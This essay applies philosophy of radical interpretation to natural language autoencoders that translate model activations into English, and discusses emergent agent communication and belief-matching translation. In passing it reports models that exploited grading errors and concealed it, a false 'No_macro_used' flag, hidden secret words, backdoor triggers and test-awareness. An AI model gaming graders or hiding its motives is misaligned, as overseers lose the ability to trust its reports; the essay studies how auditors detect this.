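Training an NLA builds in assumptions similar to charity, starting with making the verbaliser from a copy of the model, although no one gives the NLA an explicit rule about how rational or truthful the model is. Quine described reporting someone's belief as imagining ourselves into their state of mind and saying what would then be natural for us to say. Putting an activation into a copy of the model comes close to doing this literally. This method assumes that if the activation leads the copy to write "Russian", it has something to do with Russian in the original.

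Copying alone doesn't work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the copy wrote nonsense, because it had never been trained with an activation in place of a word's vector. They therefore start by training it on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a piece of text that stops at a random point and lists the four or five features that would be most important to a language model for predicting what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce this list from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

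Opus 4.5 never sees the activation. The researchers ask it what the model must be "thinking about" at that point, and they acknowledge that the question is deliberately leading. This is close to Grandy's principle, since Opus 4.5 attributes to the model what a sensible reader would be thinking in the model's place.

In the main stage of training, a Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style of the summaries. It compares the verbaliser's current probabilities for the next token with those it had just after the summary training (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). If *p* is a token's current probability and *q* its earlier one, the usual measure is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens.

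Suppose the verbaliser was originally equally likely to write "Russian" or "Slavic" at a given point, and the probabilities shift to 90% and 10%. The sum is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If a meaningless string that originally had a one-in-a-million chance became almost certain, the sum would be about 13.8. Strange wording therefore has to improve the reconstruction a lot to outweigh the penalty. The researchers choose how heavily the penalty counts, which gives NLA training a common scale for weighing fit against familiar wording. Quine saw no such scale for weighing strange beliefs against a strange grammar.

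The summaries visibly influence the renderings, which keep their style of short paragraphs with bold headings throughout training. Opus 4.5's instructions call for a last item about the very end of the text, and the rendering for the couplet about the carrot ends with an item about the "final token". The instructions also suggest words like "often" and "typically" where the model is uncertain. So the word "likely" in a rendering may be a habit from the summaries rather than a sign of how certain the model was.

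### Readable by design

In some early runs without the summaries, the reconstruction improved while the text became garbled, so the reconstructor could use text that people could not. A rendering may be unreadable without charity, but with charity its readability is no evidence that it is correct, because the training would have made the text readable anyway. Šekrst and Geld likewise attribute the fluent English to the summaries and the penalty.

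The same problem arises in software that applies charity openly. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, use theorem-proving programs to help translate philosophical arguments into formal logic. They assume that an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, and they discard translations on which it doesn't. A valid result therefore doesn't show that the original author reasoned well. Failing to find any acceptable translation would be more informative. A verbaliser has no obvious equivalent of this failure, because its training never rewards it for leaving an activation untranslated.

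The dilemma affects plausibility as well as fluency. The summary training teaches the verbaliser to write what a sensible reader might be thinking at that point in the text, so a sensible rendering is weak evidence that the model was thinking it. A claim such a reader would not have made is more informative, if something else confirms it. The references to Russian were useful partly because nothing obvious in the English prompt suggested Russian.

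### Mistaken systems

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the model in the Russian case had picked up on spurious cues, so suppose the user was an ordinary English speaker who wrote the prompt in English. Then the reading "the reply will be in Russian" was true, while "the user is a native speaker of Russian" and "someone translated this text from Russian" were both false. Davidson's charity favours the true reading. Grandy's principle also allows the other two, because the malformed training data makes either mistake understandable. Charity alone can't decide between the three readings, but testing the model on prompts that separate them could.

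Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, suggests interpreting a faulty system the way we interpret its kind in general. Suppose a certain hardware state in one model of calculator stores a particular number in register 17. In a defective calculator of that model, the same state may have different effects, but Lewis says it still stores that number.

An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to assign to a kind. If its kind includes every version of the model, the pattern might normally mark Russian-speaking users, and the checkpoint misclassified this user. But the pattern might normally come before a Russian reply if the kind includes only checkpoints that learned from the bad data, and then there was no mistake. Lewis accepts that some such cases have no definite answer.

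Using one NLA on several versions of a model assumes that the same vector means the same thing in each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically build their NLAs from early snapshots of a Claude model. They report that these NLAs also seem to work on related versions, though they did not study this carefully.

### Systems that conceal

Lewis lets interpreters infer Karl's beliefs from what he says unless he has a reason to deceive them. But they can't tell whether he has a reason until they know something about his beliefs and desires. In one method Lewis describes, they make a first guess at these, set aside the remarks that look deceptive, revise the guess and repeat until it stops changing.

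Activations seem to avoid this problem. A model's layers are trained together on the same predictions, so training usually doesn't push the lower layers to pass misleading information to the upper ones. However, the verbaliser starts as a copy of the whole model, so if the model has learned to withhold information, the verbaliser might withhold it too.

So far, the evidence suggests that a verbaliser does not inherit a tendency to hide things from the model it was copied from. One model that exploited errors in its grading system had also learned to hide this, but the motive still appeared in the renderings produced by its verbaliser. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that verbalisers may report honestly even when the original model would not, because their training rewards them for describing the activation fully.

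The copy could also have known the secret from its own weights rather than the activation. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a set-up that makes this less likely. They took models that had learned to hide a secret word in the game Taboo, and subtracted the original model's activations from those models' activations. For most of the Taboo models, NLAs produced the secret word from the difference. These NLAs were trained for the original model, which had no secret, so the word probably came from the activations.

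Charity about desires is riskier than charity about beliefs, because an auditor looking for bad goals can't start by assuming that the model's goals are good. Lewis says we should interpret Karl as wanting what he ought to want. In the case of the script with the false "No_macro_used" flag, this principle favours the interpretation that the model was careless over the interpretation that it meant to mislead the grader.

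### Concepts without an English word

Suppose an activation pattern appears only with translated prose and with writing by people using a second language. No everyday English word covers exactly these two cases, and the penalty discourages the verbaliser from inventing one. It might write "non-native speaker" for one text and "translated text" for another. Someone who trusted the most frequent claims would then settle on whichever phrase was more common, and would be wrong about half the cases the pattern covers. A full description would be better, but the verbaliser has only about 500 tokens to describe everything in the activation.

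Chalmers thinks we should be open to propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express, and that recording them may require new notation. A penalty for departing from ordinary English makes such propositions harder to discover. Lewis's preference for natural properties doesn't justify the penalty, because natural properties need not be familiar. A network that predicts text may track real similarities between texts that people have never had a reason to name.

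The model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model might not be able to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it. A verbaliser copied from that model could well have the same gap, and its readable output would not show that anything was missing.

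### Is charity part of what it is to have beliefs?

Davidson would answer the dilemma by saying that charity is required, because we can't treat something as having beliefs unless we find it largely rational. Ludwig gives the example of someone who believes that there is a gun in a desk drawer. That person must also believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers have space inside them, and much else, or the belief would not be about a gun in a drawer. Ludwig argues that experiments in which people fail simple reasoning tasks don't refute this view, since psychologists can identify the mistakes only because they already understand what the people believe and are trying to do. Lewis also holds that something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less fits Lewis's constraints.

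If this is right, an interpretation without charity is not an account of a network's beliefs at all, let alone a more neutral one. But Lewis separates the definition of belief from the empirical claim that almost every human being has states that fit it. That claim is so well confirmed that we take it for granted, but whether networks have such states is an open question. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, sometimes repeatedly gave 48 as its answer while its written calculations kept giving 24. There may be no fact about which number it believed was correct. A verbaliser would probably describe either belief in fluent English, so its output can't show that the network has beliefs in Davidson's or Lewis's sense.

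Chalmers suggests a less demanding notion, under which even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70. This avoids the debate about whether networks have minds. But the less rationality a state requires, the less reason we have to think an interpreter must assume any.

The main objection to making charity a condition on belief is that the correct interpretation then seems to depend on the interpreter. In the river example, an interpreter who follows Davidson and knows about refraction translates "tova" as "looks bent". An interpreter who follows the same principle but thinks the stick really is bent translates the same speakers' word as "bent". *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* notes that Davidson advised thinking of beliefs as "constructs" of our own theories of interpretation.

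Lewis anticipates the complaint that what Karl ought to believe is only our opinion, and asks whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair reply, but the interpretation still depends on the interpreter's opinions. His better answer is that the constraints come from the common-sense theory everyone uses to understand other people. On this view, whether Karl has a certain belief depends on what "belief" means, not on who interprets him. Lewis's version of charity also makes interpreters consider Karl's evidence, which reduces the effect of their own knowledge, so both interpreters at the river could arrive at "bent".

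This answer is hard to apply to an NLA. The summaries that shape its translations are guesses generated by one model from one set of instructions, and nobody has shown that they match the common-sense theory Lewis meant.

### Varying the assumptions

Researchers could measure how much the renderings depend on these guesses. They could train several NLAs for the same model, with summaries by people or by another company's model, with instructions that never ask what the model is thinking, or with a weaker penalty. They could then give every NLA the same activations and keep only the claims that nearly all the NLAs produce. This resembles one of the options Lewis considers for when several equally good interpretations of Karl conflict, which is to attribute to Karl only what the interpretations agree on.

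The computing required seems manageable for a medium-sized model. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 graphics processors for the main stage of training. In the Russian case, a reference to Russian would probably pass this test, and "the user is a native speaker" might not. The translation would be vaguer without the second claim, but readers would know that the exact wording depended on how researchers had trained the decoder.

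Anthropic's current practice of trusting claims that recur at several positions does not test this. The claims all come from one verbaliser trained on one set of summaries, so a bias in the summaries could make false claims about the model recur as consistently as true ones.

Agreement between different NLAs would not prove a claim either. They would all write in English, and their underlying models would have learned from much of the same text, so they could make the same mistake. Requiring agreement could also discard a true claim because one NLA translates poorly. To limit this, researchers could first exclude any NLA that does badly on activations whose content they already know. They would also have to decide when two renderings make the same claim. "The user is Russian" and "the user's first language is Russian" look close enough to count as agreement, but the first can be false and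 the second true if the user is from Kazakhstan.

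## Same behaviour and same meaning

To compare a translation with the original message, or with another decoder's translation, we need a standard for when two expressions mean the same thing. A natural standard is that two messages mean the same thing if swapping them makes no difference, but this doesn't specify what must stay the same. Researchers who train agents to communicate often check whether the agents succeed at their task, but success reveals very little about what the messages mean.

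### Four kinds of equivalence

Suppose a speaker sends a message about the speaker's own situation, and a listener then acts. Two messages can be equivalent in at least four ways:

- Same success: the pair does equally well at the task whichever message the listener receives.
- Same action: the listener does the same thing after either message.
- Same belief: a listener who knew when the speaker sends each message would draw the same conclusions about the speaker's situation from either.
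- Same causal role: the same things cause both messages, and both have the same effects on every other state in the system, including effects that never show in an action.

Each relation is usually stricter than the one above it. In a fire, "Take the left stairs" and "Take the right stairs" work equally well if both staircases are safe, but they lead to different actions. "The left stairs are full of smoke" and "The left stairs have collapsed" both send the listener to the right, but they produce different beliefs. If the speaker has two signals for collapsed stairs and picks one at random, both support the same belief, but one might leave a trace in the listener's memory that the other does not.

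I say "usually" because an actual listener may not draw the conclusions a message supports. Someone who has learned only one of two synonyms will act on that one and ignore the other.

### The hexagon and the lever

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) gives an example in which preserving the action requires a different translation from preserving the belief. The first player secretly receives one of three shapes and sends a word. The shapes are a large one with few sides, a small one with many sides, and a large hexagon, which counts as many-sided. The second player must then pull a lever marked "large" or one marked "small", depending on the shape's size.

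One language has a name for each shape, so its speakers can win every time. The other has only the words "few" and "many", and its speakers can win at most two times out of three. "Few" always refers to a large shape, but "many" could refer to either of two equally likely shapes of different sizes. A translator has to put "hexagon" into the second language.

| Translation of "hexagon" | What the listener believes | Chance of pulling the right lever |
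|---|---|---|
| "few" | It is the few-sided shape, which is false | 100% |
| "many" | It is the small many-sided shape or the hexagon, with equal probability | 50%, if the listener guesses |

Translating the message as "few" leads the listener to the right lever but misleads them, while "many" gives them the most accurate belief possible in the language but loses some games. Andreas and colleagues base their translation formula on accurate belief because they want people to form true beliefs about how a system works as well as to cooperate with it.

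The advantage of "few" also disappears when the listener has a different task. If the second player had to say how many sides the shape has, "few" would produce the wrong answer every time. People who audit a model often have a different task too, because they read renderings to answer questions nobody had in mind during training.

The example assumes we know what the original word means. If two agents had trained only on the lever game, they would have no reason to distinguish the hexagon from the other large shape. They might use one message for both, and then the best translation would be "large", which the second language has no word for.

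Model stitching can produce something like the misleading translation. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple trained map, the stitch. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that the combination can perform as well as the second network did alone without the two networks representing similar information, although researchers have often taken such performance to mean that they do.

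In one experiment, Smith and colleagues took the early layers from a network that classified patches of plain colour and the late layers from a network that recognised grey handwritten digits. They assigned a digit to each colour and trained the stitch on the patches. The combined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with about 99% for the original digit network on digits. Clusters of random vectors also worked. Presumably the stitch had learned to turn "red" into something that the late layers treat as a handwritten zero, so the answer was right but the description of the image was false. A later paper, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, attributes the problem to the test ignoring which changes to the input each network is insensitive to. A network that recognises shapes should be insensitive to colour, and one that recognises colours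 should be insensitive to shape.

### Talking successfully about noise

Trained agents can tell each other which picture to pick without describing what the pictures show. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated an earlier experiment in which a sender and a receiver see the same two photographs of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knows which photograph is the target and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver sees the photographs in random order and must pick the target. After training, the agents did this almost perfectly with new photographs, so an observer might have translated their symbols as "beaver", "bayonet" and so on.

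The agents received each photograph as a vector from an image-recognition network. Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced these vectors with random noise, which depicts nothing, and the agents still picked the target 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder version of the game, the two agents trained on different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so they could not rely on the details of one picture. These agents succeeded 83% of the time with new photographs and 87% with noise.

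Success with noise shows only that the agents can succeed without concepts, and they might still have used concepts when they had real photographs. But the researchers also measured how similar the sender's representations of different photographs were. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original vectors and −0.27 in the sender's representation. For pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94. The receiver had nearly the same pattern of similarities, so the two agents' representations had come to match each other while reflecting less of what the pictures show.

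With noise, the sender's preferred symbol also changed in more than 99% of pairs when the other image became the target. The symbols therefore seem to express a comparison between the two images, and an accurate translation might be "the one with more of this property", where the property has no English name. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games (2021)* argues that these results should not be very surprising, because agents can win such games by giving each image a kind of hash code, a short label computed from low-level details, perhaps even single pixels.

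Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that the design of the game permits this. In a small example, a speaker has only two messages for four equally common images, two of dogs and two of trucks. A sorted code uses one message for the dogs and the other for the trucks, while a mixed code uses each message for one dog and one truck. The listener has to tell the target from a second image drawn at random from all four. Under either code, the second image goes with the other message half the time, and the listener wins. The rest of the time the listener has to guess, and so wins 75% of the time overall.

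In general, the best code for a game with one wrong candidate is the one with the smallest sum of *P*(*m*)² over all messages, where *P*(*m*) is the probability that the speaker sends message *m*. The sum is ½ for both codes here. It depends only on how often the speaker uses each message, not on which images share a message.

If the listener has to reconstruct the image instead, the sorted code does better. Suppose we place the images on a line by similarity, with the dogs at 1 and 2 and the trucks at 9 and 10. The listener names a point, and the penalty is its squared distance from the target. With the sorted code, the best guesses are 1.5 and 9.5, and the average penalty is 0.25. With the mixed code, the best guesses are 5 and 6, and the average penalty is 16. Ben Zion and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that in every optimal code for reconstruction, images that share a message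 are more alike on average than images paired at random.

The proof shows that an arbitrary code can be optimal for picking out a target, but training may still find a more meaningful one. In experiments with pictures of simple shapes, agents trained to pick out the target grouped images that varied about 18% less than random groups of the same sizes, compared with about 48% less for agents trained to reconstruct images. The agents trained to pick out the target had less meaningful groups, but they chose correctly from 41 images 62% of the time, against 32% for the others. The researchers measured likeness by the distance between input vectors, which is only a rough guide to whether two pictures show similar things.

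### Messages that nobody uses

A message can also carry information without communicating it to anyone. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where messages relate to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. They trained pairs of agents on short games whose payoffs changed every round. The agents exchanged messages, then chose their actions at the same time.

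The messages predicted the sender's next action, but this doesn't show that the agents were announcing their plans, as they seemed to be. The researchers trained other agents in the same way, except that they replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. These agents' original messages predicted their actions about as well, even though no agent received them. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and action, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, was 0.198 with the replacement and 0.202 without it.

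This happened because each agent computed its message and its action from the same internal layers. Those layers had learned to separate situations that call for different actions, and the messages reflected that separation by accident. When the researchers gave the messages a network of their own, the figure fell to 0.028. They also changed the messages of trained agents and found practically no effect on the receiver's action in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The receiver could predict the sender's action about as well without the message, from the payoffs alone.

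Researchers have since disagreed about what counts as listening. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era (2020)* defines it by a message's effect on the receiver's states and behaviour. *Emergent Language (2024)*, another survey, also includes cases in which the receiver processes a message and then disregards it. The broader definition suits activations better, because a model can also process information and then disregard it. Claude Opus 4.6 may have done this with the result from its rigged code tool. A test of the answer alone would have missed the tool's result, even if the model had processed it.

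### Information and use

The finding by Lowe and colleagues is awkward for anyone who wants a single condition for meaning. Chalmers sorts philosophers' proposed conditions into two main kinds. According to information principles, a state represents what it carries information about, which is roughly what it correlates with in the relevant circumstances. For example, some visual neurons represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such edges are present, and did so in the environment where the animal evolved. According to use principles, a state represents whatever it helps the system deal with, as shown by the processing and behaviour it causes.

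Interpretability researchers study both the information a state carries and how the network uses it. They collect the inputs that activate the state, or train a classifier to read some property from it, to learn what information it carries. They then study its use by altering the state and watching the output.

The messages in Lowe's games carry information about the sender's next action, but the other agent doesn't use them. The translation "The sender is about to take action 1" would correctly describe what a message reveals, but "The sender is telling the other agent its plan" would be wrong. A decoder that reads activations can make the same mistake when it finds information that later layers don't use.

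Chalmers thinks that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, for which use works better. Use still leaves some meanings indeterminate, so many theorists now appeal to both information and use.

### Texas, three cities or the urban South

Information principles have trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose a state in someone's brain is active when they see a dog, and occasionally when they see a fox in poor light. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the person mistook the fox for a dog. But the state correlates even better with "dog or fox", and on that interpretation there was no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem.

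Suppose a state in a language model is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It might mean Texas, one of those three cities, or large southern cities. Trying more inputs helps at first. If the state is inactive for Atlanta, it probably doesn't mean large southern cities. If it is active for Marfa, a small town in west Texas, it doesn't mean just the three cities either. But suppose it is also active for Shreveport, a Louisiana city near the Texas border. Either the state means Texas and the model has wrongly placed Shreveport there, or the state means "Texas or Shreveport" and the model has made no error. More examples can't settle which, because any other place outside Texas that activates the state could be added to the list in the same way.

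One reply is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, which excludes foxes seen in fog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* compares this to the rings in a tree stump, which give the tree's age only if the weather was normal while it grew. For a language model, normal conditions might be the kind of text it trained on, so if Shreveport activates the state only in garbled prompts, we can ignore it. If Shreveport activates the state in ordinary prose too, perhaps the state never meant Texas, and "the area around Texas" is a better translation.

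This reply doesn't remove the intermediate causes. Even in perfect light, a dog affects the brain only through an image on the retina, and the reply doesn't explain why the state means the dog and not the image. Language models have a version of this problem, because everything reaches them as tokens. A state could be about Texas or about the words that tend to occur with "Texas". In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober consider 8 basic theories that define content purely by probabilities and causes, along with 240 hybrids, and say the hard problem is to handle disjunctions and intermediate causes at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no account of which causes fix content has won general agreement.

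How the model uses the internal state gives different evidence about Shreveport. If the internal state leads the model to answer "Austin" when asked for the state capital, that favours the translation "Texas" over "the three cities" and "large southern cities". If the model also answers "Austin" when asked about Shreveport, it is treating Shreveport as part of Texas, which we can reasonably call a mistake. If it answers "Baton Rouge", the internal state may be active without affecting the answer as it does for Dallas.

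How the model uses a state would not be enough on its own to establish what the state means. A state that produces "Austin" might mean "Say 'Austin' next". We can rule this out if the state also makes the model more likely to mention the Alamo, or if it is active long before anyone asks about a capital. Causes and effects together favour "Texas" over the other candidates mentioned so far. They don't distinguish "Texas" from "the state whose capital is Austin", but few readers of a translation would need that distinction.

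The problem is more serious when researchers ask whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic's measure of this suspicion is higher on tests than in ordinary conversations, and it falls when researchers make the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked only artificial wording, or the usual format of a benchmark, would show the same pattern. Researchers could help separate these explanations by trying artificial prompts that are plainly not tests, such as a puzzle that a teacher has written and wants proofread. The state's effects on behaviour are also evidence. A model that believes it is being watched might follow rules more carefully, but there is no reason to expect this effect from a state that only detects benchmark formatting.

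### Could use be all there is to meaning?

Some philosophers hold that the meaning of a signal or a state consists entirely in how it is used. Lewis's signalling conventions illustrate this view. In his example, the sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea, and Paul Revere sees the lanterns and gives the matching warning. Two lanterns mean "by sea" only because the sexton and Revere both follow this rule. If they had agreed on the opposite rule, the same two lanterns would have meant "by land".

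Functional-role theories extend this idea to mental states. In these theories, a state's meaning is its role, which includes what causes it, how it combines with other states and what they lead to together. The philosopher Ned Block recommended this kind of approach for cognitive science in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). The approach works well for words like "and". Nothing in the world correlates with "and", but someone who infers "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and infers each of these from the combination, surely knows what the word means.

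The role has to include other states because a state's effects usually depend on them. A person who wants an ice cream cone won't reach for one if they think it is a tube of axle grease. A message's effects also depend on the listener's other states, so two messages that lead to the same action now may lead to different actions if the listener's goal changes.

The hexagon example is therefore not a counterexample to the functional-role view. "Few" and "hexagon" lead to the same lever in one game, but they would lead to different actions in a game about sides, and on this view meaning depends on a message's role in every game. Training also supports the view, because it strengthens or weakens whatever affects a network's output. It could therefore never teach a network a difference in meaning that had no effect on what the network does. The accidental messages in Lowe's games are not an exception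 if, as this view implies, they have no meaning for the agents.

Michael Dummett went further in thinking that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we would have as much right to say that it knows what the words mean as we have to say so of a human, however different its internal mechanisms were.

### The look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block quotes this remark and argues that the mechanisms do matter. His example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would respond sensibly to anything anyone might say. Yet Block thinks it has no intelligence of its own, because it only looks up lines that its programmers thought of.

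Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist was a crude machine of this kind. It had about two hundred lines of code and searched for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father, and it could have asked the same thing if they had typed "My father is afraid of nobody". Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

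Block uses the example to discuss intelligence, but it also applies to translation. Suppose we ask the table for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it prints "Austin". A translation that described the table as working out that Dallas is in Texas would be false, because the table has no internal state that connects this answer with its answers about Houston. Another system could give the same answers in every possible conversation and actually work out that Dallas is in Texas.

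Nobody could build Block's table, since even ten-token prompts are too numerous to list and an hour of conversation runs to thousands of tokens. Block needs only a case that is possible in principle, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. The table's impossible size matters more for interpreting real networks, because a network that answers a vast range of questions with limited storage has to reuse its states. A state that it reuses for Dallas, Houston and Marfa is a good candidate for meaning "Texas". But a network can still memorise the answer to one common question and compute the answers to others, so a single correct answer doesn't show which it did.

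A functional-role theorist can give a better reply: the table refutes Dummett's theory but not their own. The states inside the table have different causes and effects from the states inside a system that reasons about Texas, so a theory that counts internal roles will give them different meanings. Block could therefore consistently argue against behaviourism in 1981 and recommend a functional-role theory five years later.

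However, this reply makes the standard hard for any translation to meet, because no English sentence has the same causes and effects in a human reader as an activation has in a network. Block himself warns against demanding too close a match. He imagines Martians who behave just like us but whose minds work differently, just as one program might draw inferences directly from English sentences while another first translates them into logical notation. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

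A translation can therefore preserve only part of a state's causal role, and which part matters depends on the translation's content. "This is about Texas" is true only if the state responds to places in Texas and affects the model's later output about them. "The model worked out that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital is Austin" also requires those two steps to happen in that order, so it would be false if the network had memorised the answer.

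## Translating agents' messages by matching beliefs

An English sentence can't have all the same causes and effects as a vector, but it can leave a listener with the same belief. In 2017, Andreas and colleagues expressed this standard of matching beliefs as a formula and used it to translate the messages of trained agents. Because the formula defines a correct translation, we can work out what a good score does and doesn't show.

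### Two policies for one game

In one of their games, two players must each drive a car to a goal on a small grid of roads without colliding. Neither player can see the other's car, but they can send each other messages. A player's policy gives the probability of sending each message in each situation, and the probability of taking each action after seeing the road and hearing a message. Andreas and colleagues treat these probabilities as the player's language.

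Their translator needs two policies for the same game, one for agents that trained together and send vectors of 64 numbers, and one for people. The researchers paid pairs of online workers to play the driving game, told them that they were driving in thick fog, and limited each message to three words. They collected 382 games with more than 2,000 messages, and used 282 of the games to train a small network to predict how likely people are to use each phrase in a given situation.

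The agents and the people never talk to each other, and nobody tells the translator which phrase goes with which vector. The only link between the two languages is that their speakers use them in the same kinds of situations in the game.

### The trouble with frequent phrases

The obvious way to translate a vector, picking the phrase that people use most often in the situations where agents send it, can fail because two speakers in the same situation may be saying different things. Ordinary machine translation works in roughly this way, but it learns from sentences that human translators have already paired. In a talk about their paper, Andreas and colleagues give the example of a person who looks at a difficult formula and says "not sure". If speakers of the other language sometimes say "dunno" when they see the formula but more often say "yes", the most frequent match for "not sure" is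 "yes".

The obvious method also favours phrases that people use everywhere. Suppose a car spends a quarter of its time in the intersection, and the agents send a certain vector only from there. People say "going" 60% of the time wherever they are. They say "in intersection" 10% of the time when they are there and never elsewhere. The method translates the vector as "going" because that is the most frequent match, but a listener learns nothing from "going" about where the car is. From "in intersection", the listener would learn that the car is in the intersection, just as they would from the vector.

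### Meaning as a belief

Let *s* be the speaker's situation, *c* what the listener can see, and *z* a message. Andreas and colleagues define the meaning of *z*, for a listener who sees *c*, as the probability that this listener should give to each possible situation after receiving *z*. Bayes' rule supplies the probabilities:

β(*s* | *z*, *c*) = *p*(*z* | *s*) *p*(*s* | *c*) / Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *p*(*z* | *s*′) *p*(*s*′ | *c*)

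*p*(*s* | *c*) is the probability of the situation before the message arrives, and *p*(*z* | *s*) is how likely the speaker is to send *z* in that situation. The sum runs over every situation the speaker could be in, so the resulting probabilities add up to 1. In the example above, the vector raises the probability that the car is in the intersection from 25% to 100%. "In intersection" does the same, and "going" leaves it at 25%.

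To compare two beliefs, the researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used to keep an NLA's verbaliser close to its summaries. For each situation, they divide its probability under the original message by its probability under the translation and take the logarithm. They then average these logarithms, weighting each by the situation's probability under the original message. The result is zero if the beliefs are identical and infinite if the translation rules out a situation that the original allows.

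In the lever game, "hexagon" makes the listener certain the shape is a hexagon and "many" makes them 50% sure of it, so the divergence of "many" is ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69. "Few" rules the hexagon out, so its divergence is infinite. Belief matching therefore chooses "many".

The same message can support different beliefs in listeners who see different things. The final score for translating *z* as *z*′ is therefore an average over contexts:

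*q*(*z*, *z*′) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c* | *z*) *D*(β(*z*, *c*) ‖ β(*z*′, *c*))

*D* is the divergence, and *p*(*c* | *z*) is how often the listener is in context *c* when the speaker sends *z*. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest *q*.

This version of the score follows the paper's explanation, which refers to contexts where the original message is likely. The formula Andreas and colleagues printed differs slightly because it weights each case by how likely both messages are. It therefore ignores cases where nobody would use the translation, which are often the cases where the translation is most misleading. No shape is both a hexagon and few-sided, so the infinite divergence of "few" gets a weight of zero.

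The difference can hide a bad translation. Suppose a listener has to pick a target from one of two pairs of colours: crimson and sky blue, or scarlet and navy. One language has a word for the reds, crimson and scarlet, and the other has a word for the dark colours, crimson and navy. Translating "red" as "dark" works for the first pair but makes the listener pick navy when the target is scarlet. With the printed weights, the second pair doesn't count towards the score because neither of its colours is both red and dark, so the translation gets a perfect score of zero.

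### Estimating the score

Even a small game has too many combinations of situations to add up. Andreas (2018), in *Learning from Language*, gives the full procedure for estimating the score by sampling:

1. Draw a situation for the speaker and a context for the listener from the game.
2. Draw a distractor, which is another situation the speaker could have been in, given what the listener sees.
3. Work out how strongly the vector favours the true situation over the distractor, and how strongly the candidate phrase does. Calculate the divergence between these two beliefs.
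4. Repeat this many times and average the results, giving more weight to situations in which the messages are likely.
5. Do the same for every phrase on a fixed list and choose the phrase with the lowest average.

Suppose the true situation and the distractor start out equally likely, and the agents are four times as likely to send the vector in the true situation. The vector then supports a belief of 80% to 20%. If people say "going" equally often in both situations, that phrase supports 50% to 50%, and its divergence from the vector is about 0.19. If they say "near goal" 9% of the time in the true situation and 1% in the distractor, that phrase supports 90% to 10%, and its divergence is about 0.04. "Near goal" is therefore the closer match on this sample, although people rarely say it.

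The calculation uses the probability that an agent sends one exact vector, which may never occur twice. Andreas and colleagues dealt with this partly by adding random noise to every message. With noise, any vector has some probability in any situation, and similar vectors have similar probabilities. The amount of noise helps determine which vectors count as nearly the same message. Language models don't usually add noise to their activations, so anyone applying the method to them would have to choose how much to add, and the translations could depend on that choice.

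An agent's message can depend on its memory of earlier moves as well as on what it sees now. The researchers also simplified this part of the problem. To avoid averaging over every possible memory, they trained a second network to predict the agent's messages without access to that memory. If two cars are in the same position but send different vectors because they arrived by different routes, the translator cannot describe that difference.

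### What a low score guarantees

Belief matching doesn't measure the listener's actions, so a translation could in principle preserve beliefs and still reduce the listener's reward. Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on this loss in their Proposition 1, which applies when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the listener chooses the action with the highest expected reward given their belief. If every translation scores at most *D*, the listener's expected reward is at most √(2*D*) lower than that of a listener who knows the original language.

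The proof uses δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs assign to any claim about the speaker's situation. Since rewards are between 0 and 1, exchanging one belief for the other changes the expected reward of any action by at most δ. The best action under the original belief therefore seems at most δ worse to a listener who hears the translation. That listener picks an action that seems at least as good, and its expected reward under the original belief is at most δ lower than it seems, so the total loss is at most 2δ. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most √(*D*/2), which makes the loss at most √(2*D*). Another standard inequality extends this bound to averages over contexts.

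The proof works if the averages give each context the weight it has when the speaker sends the original message. With the printed weights, the guarantee fails for "red" and "dark". The score is zero, so the listener should lose nothing, but picks the wrong colour whenever the target is scarlet.

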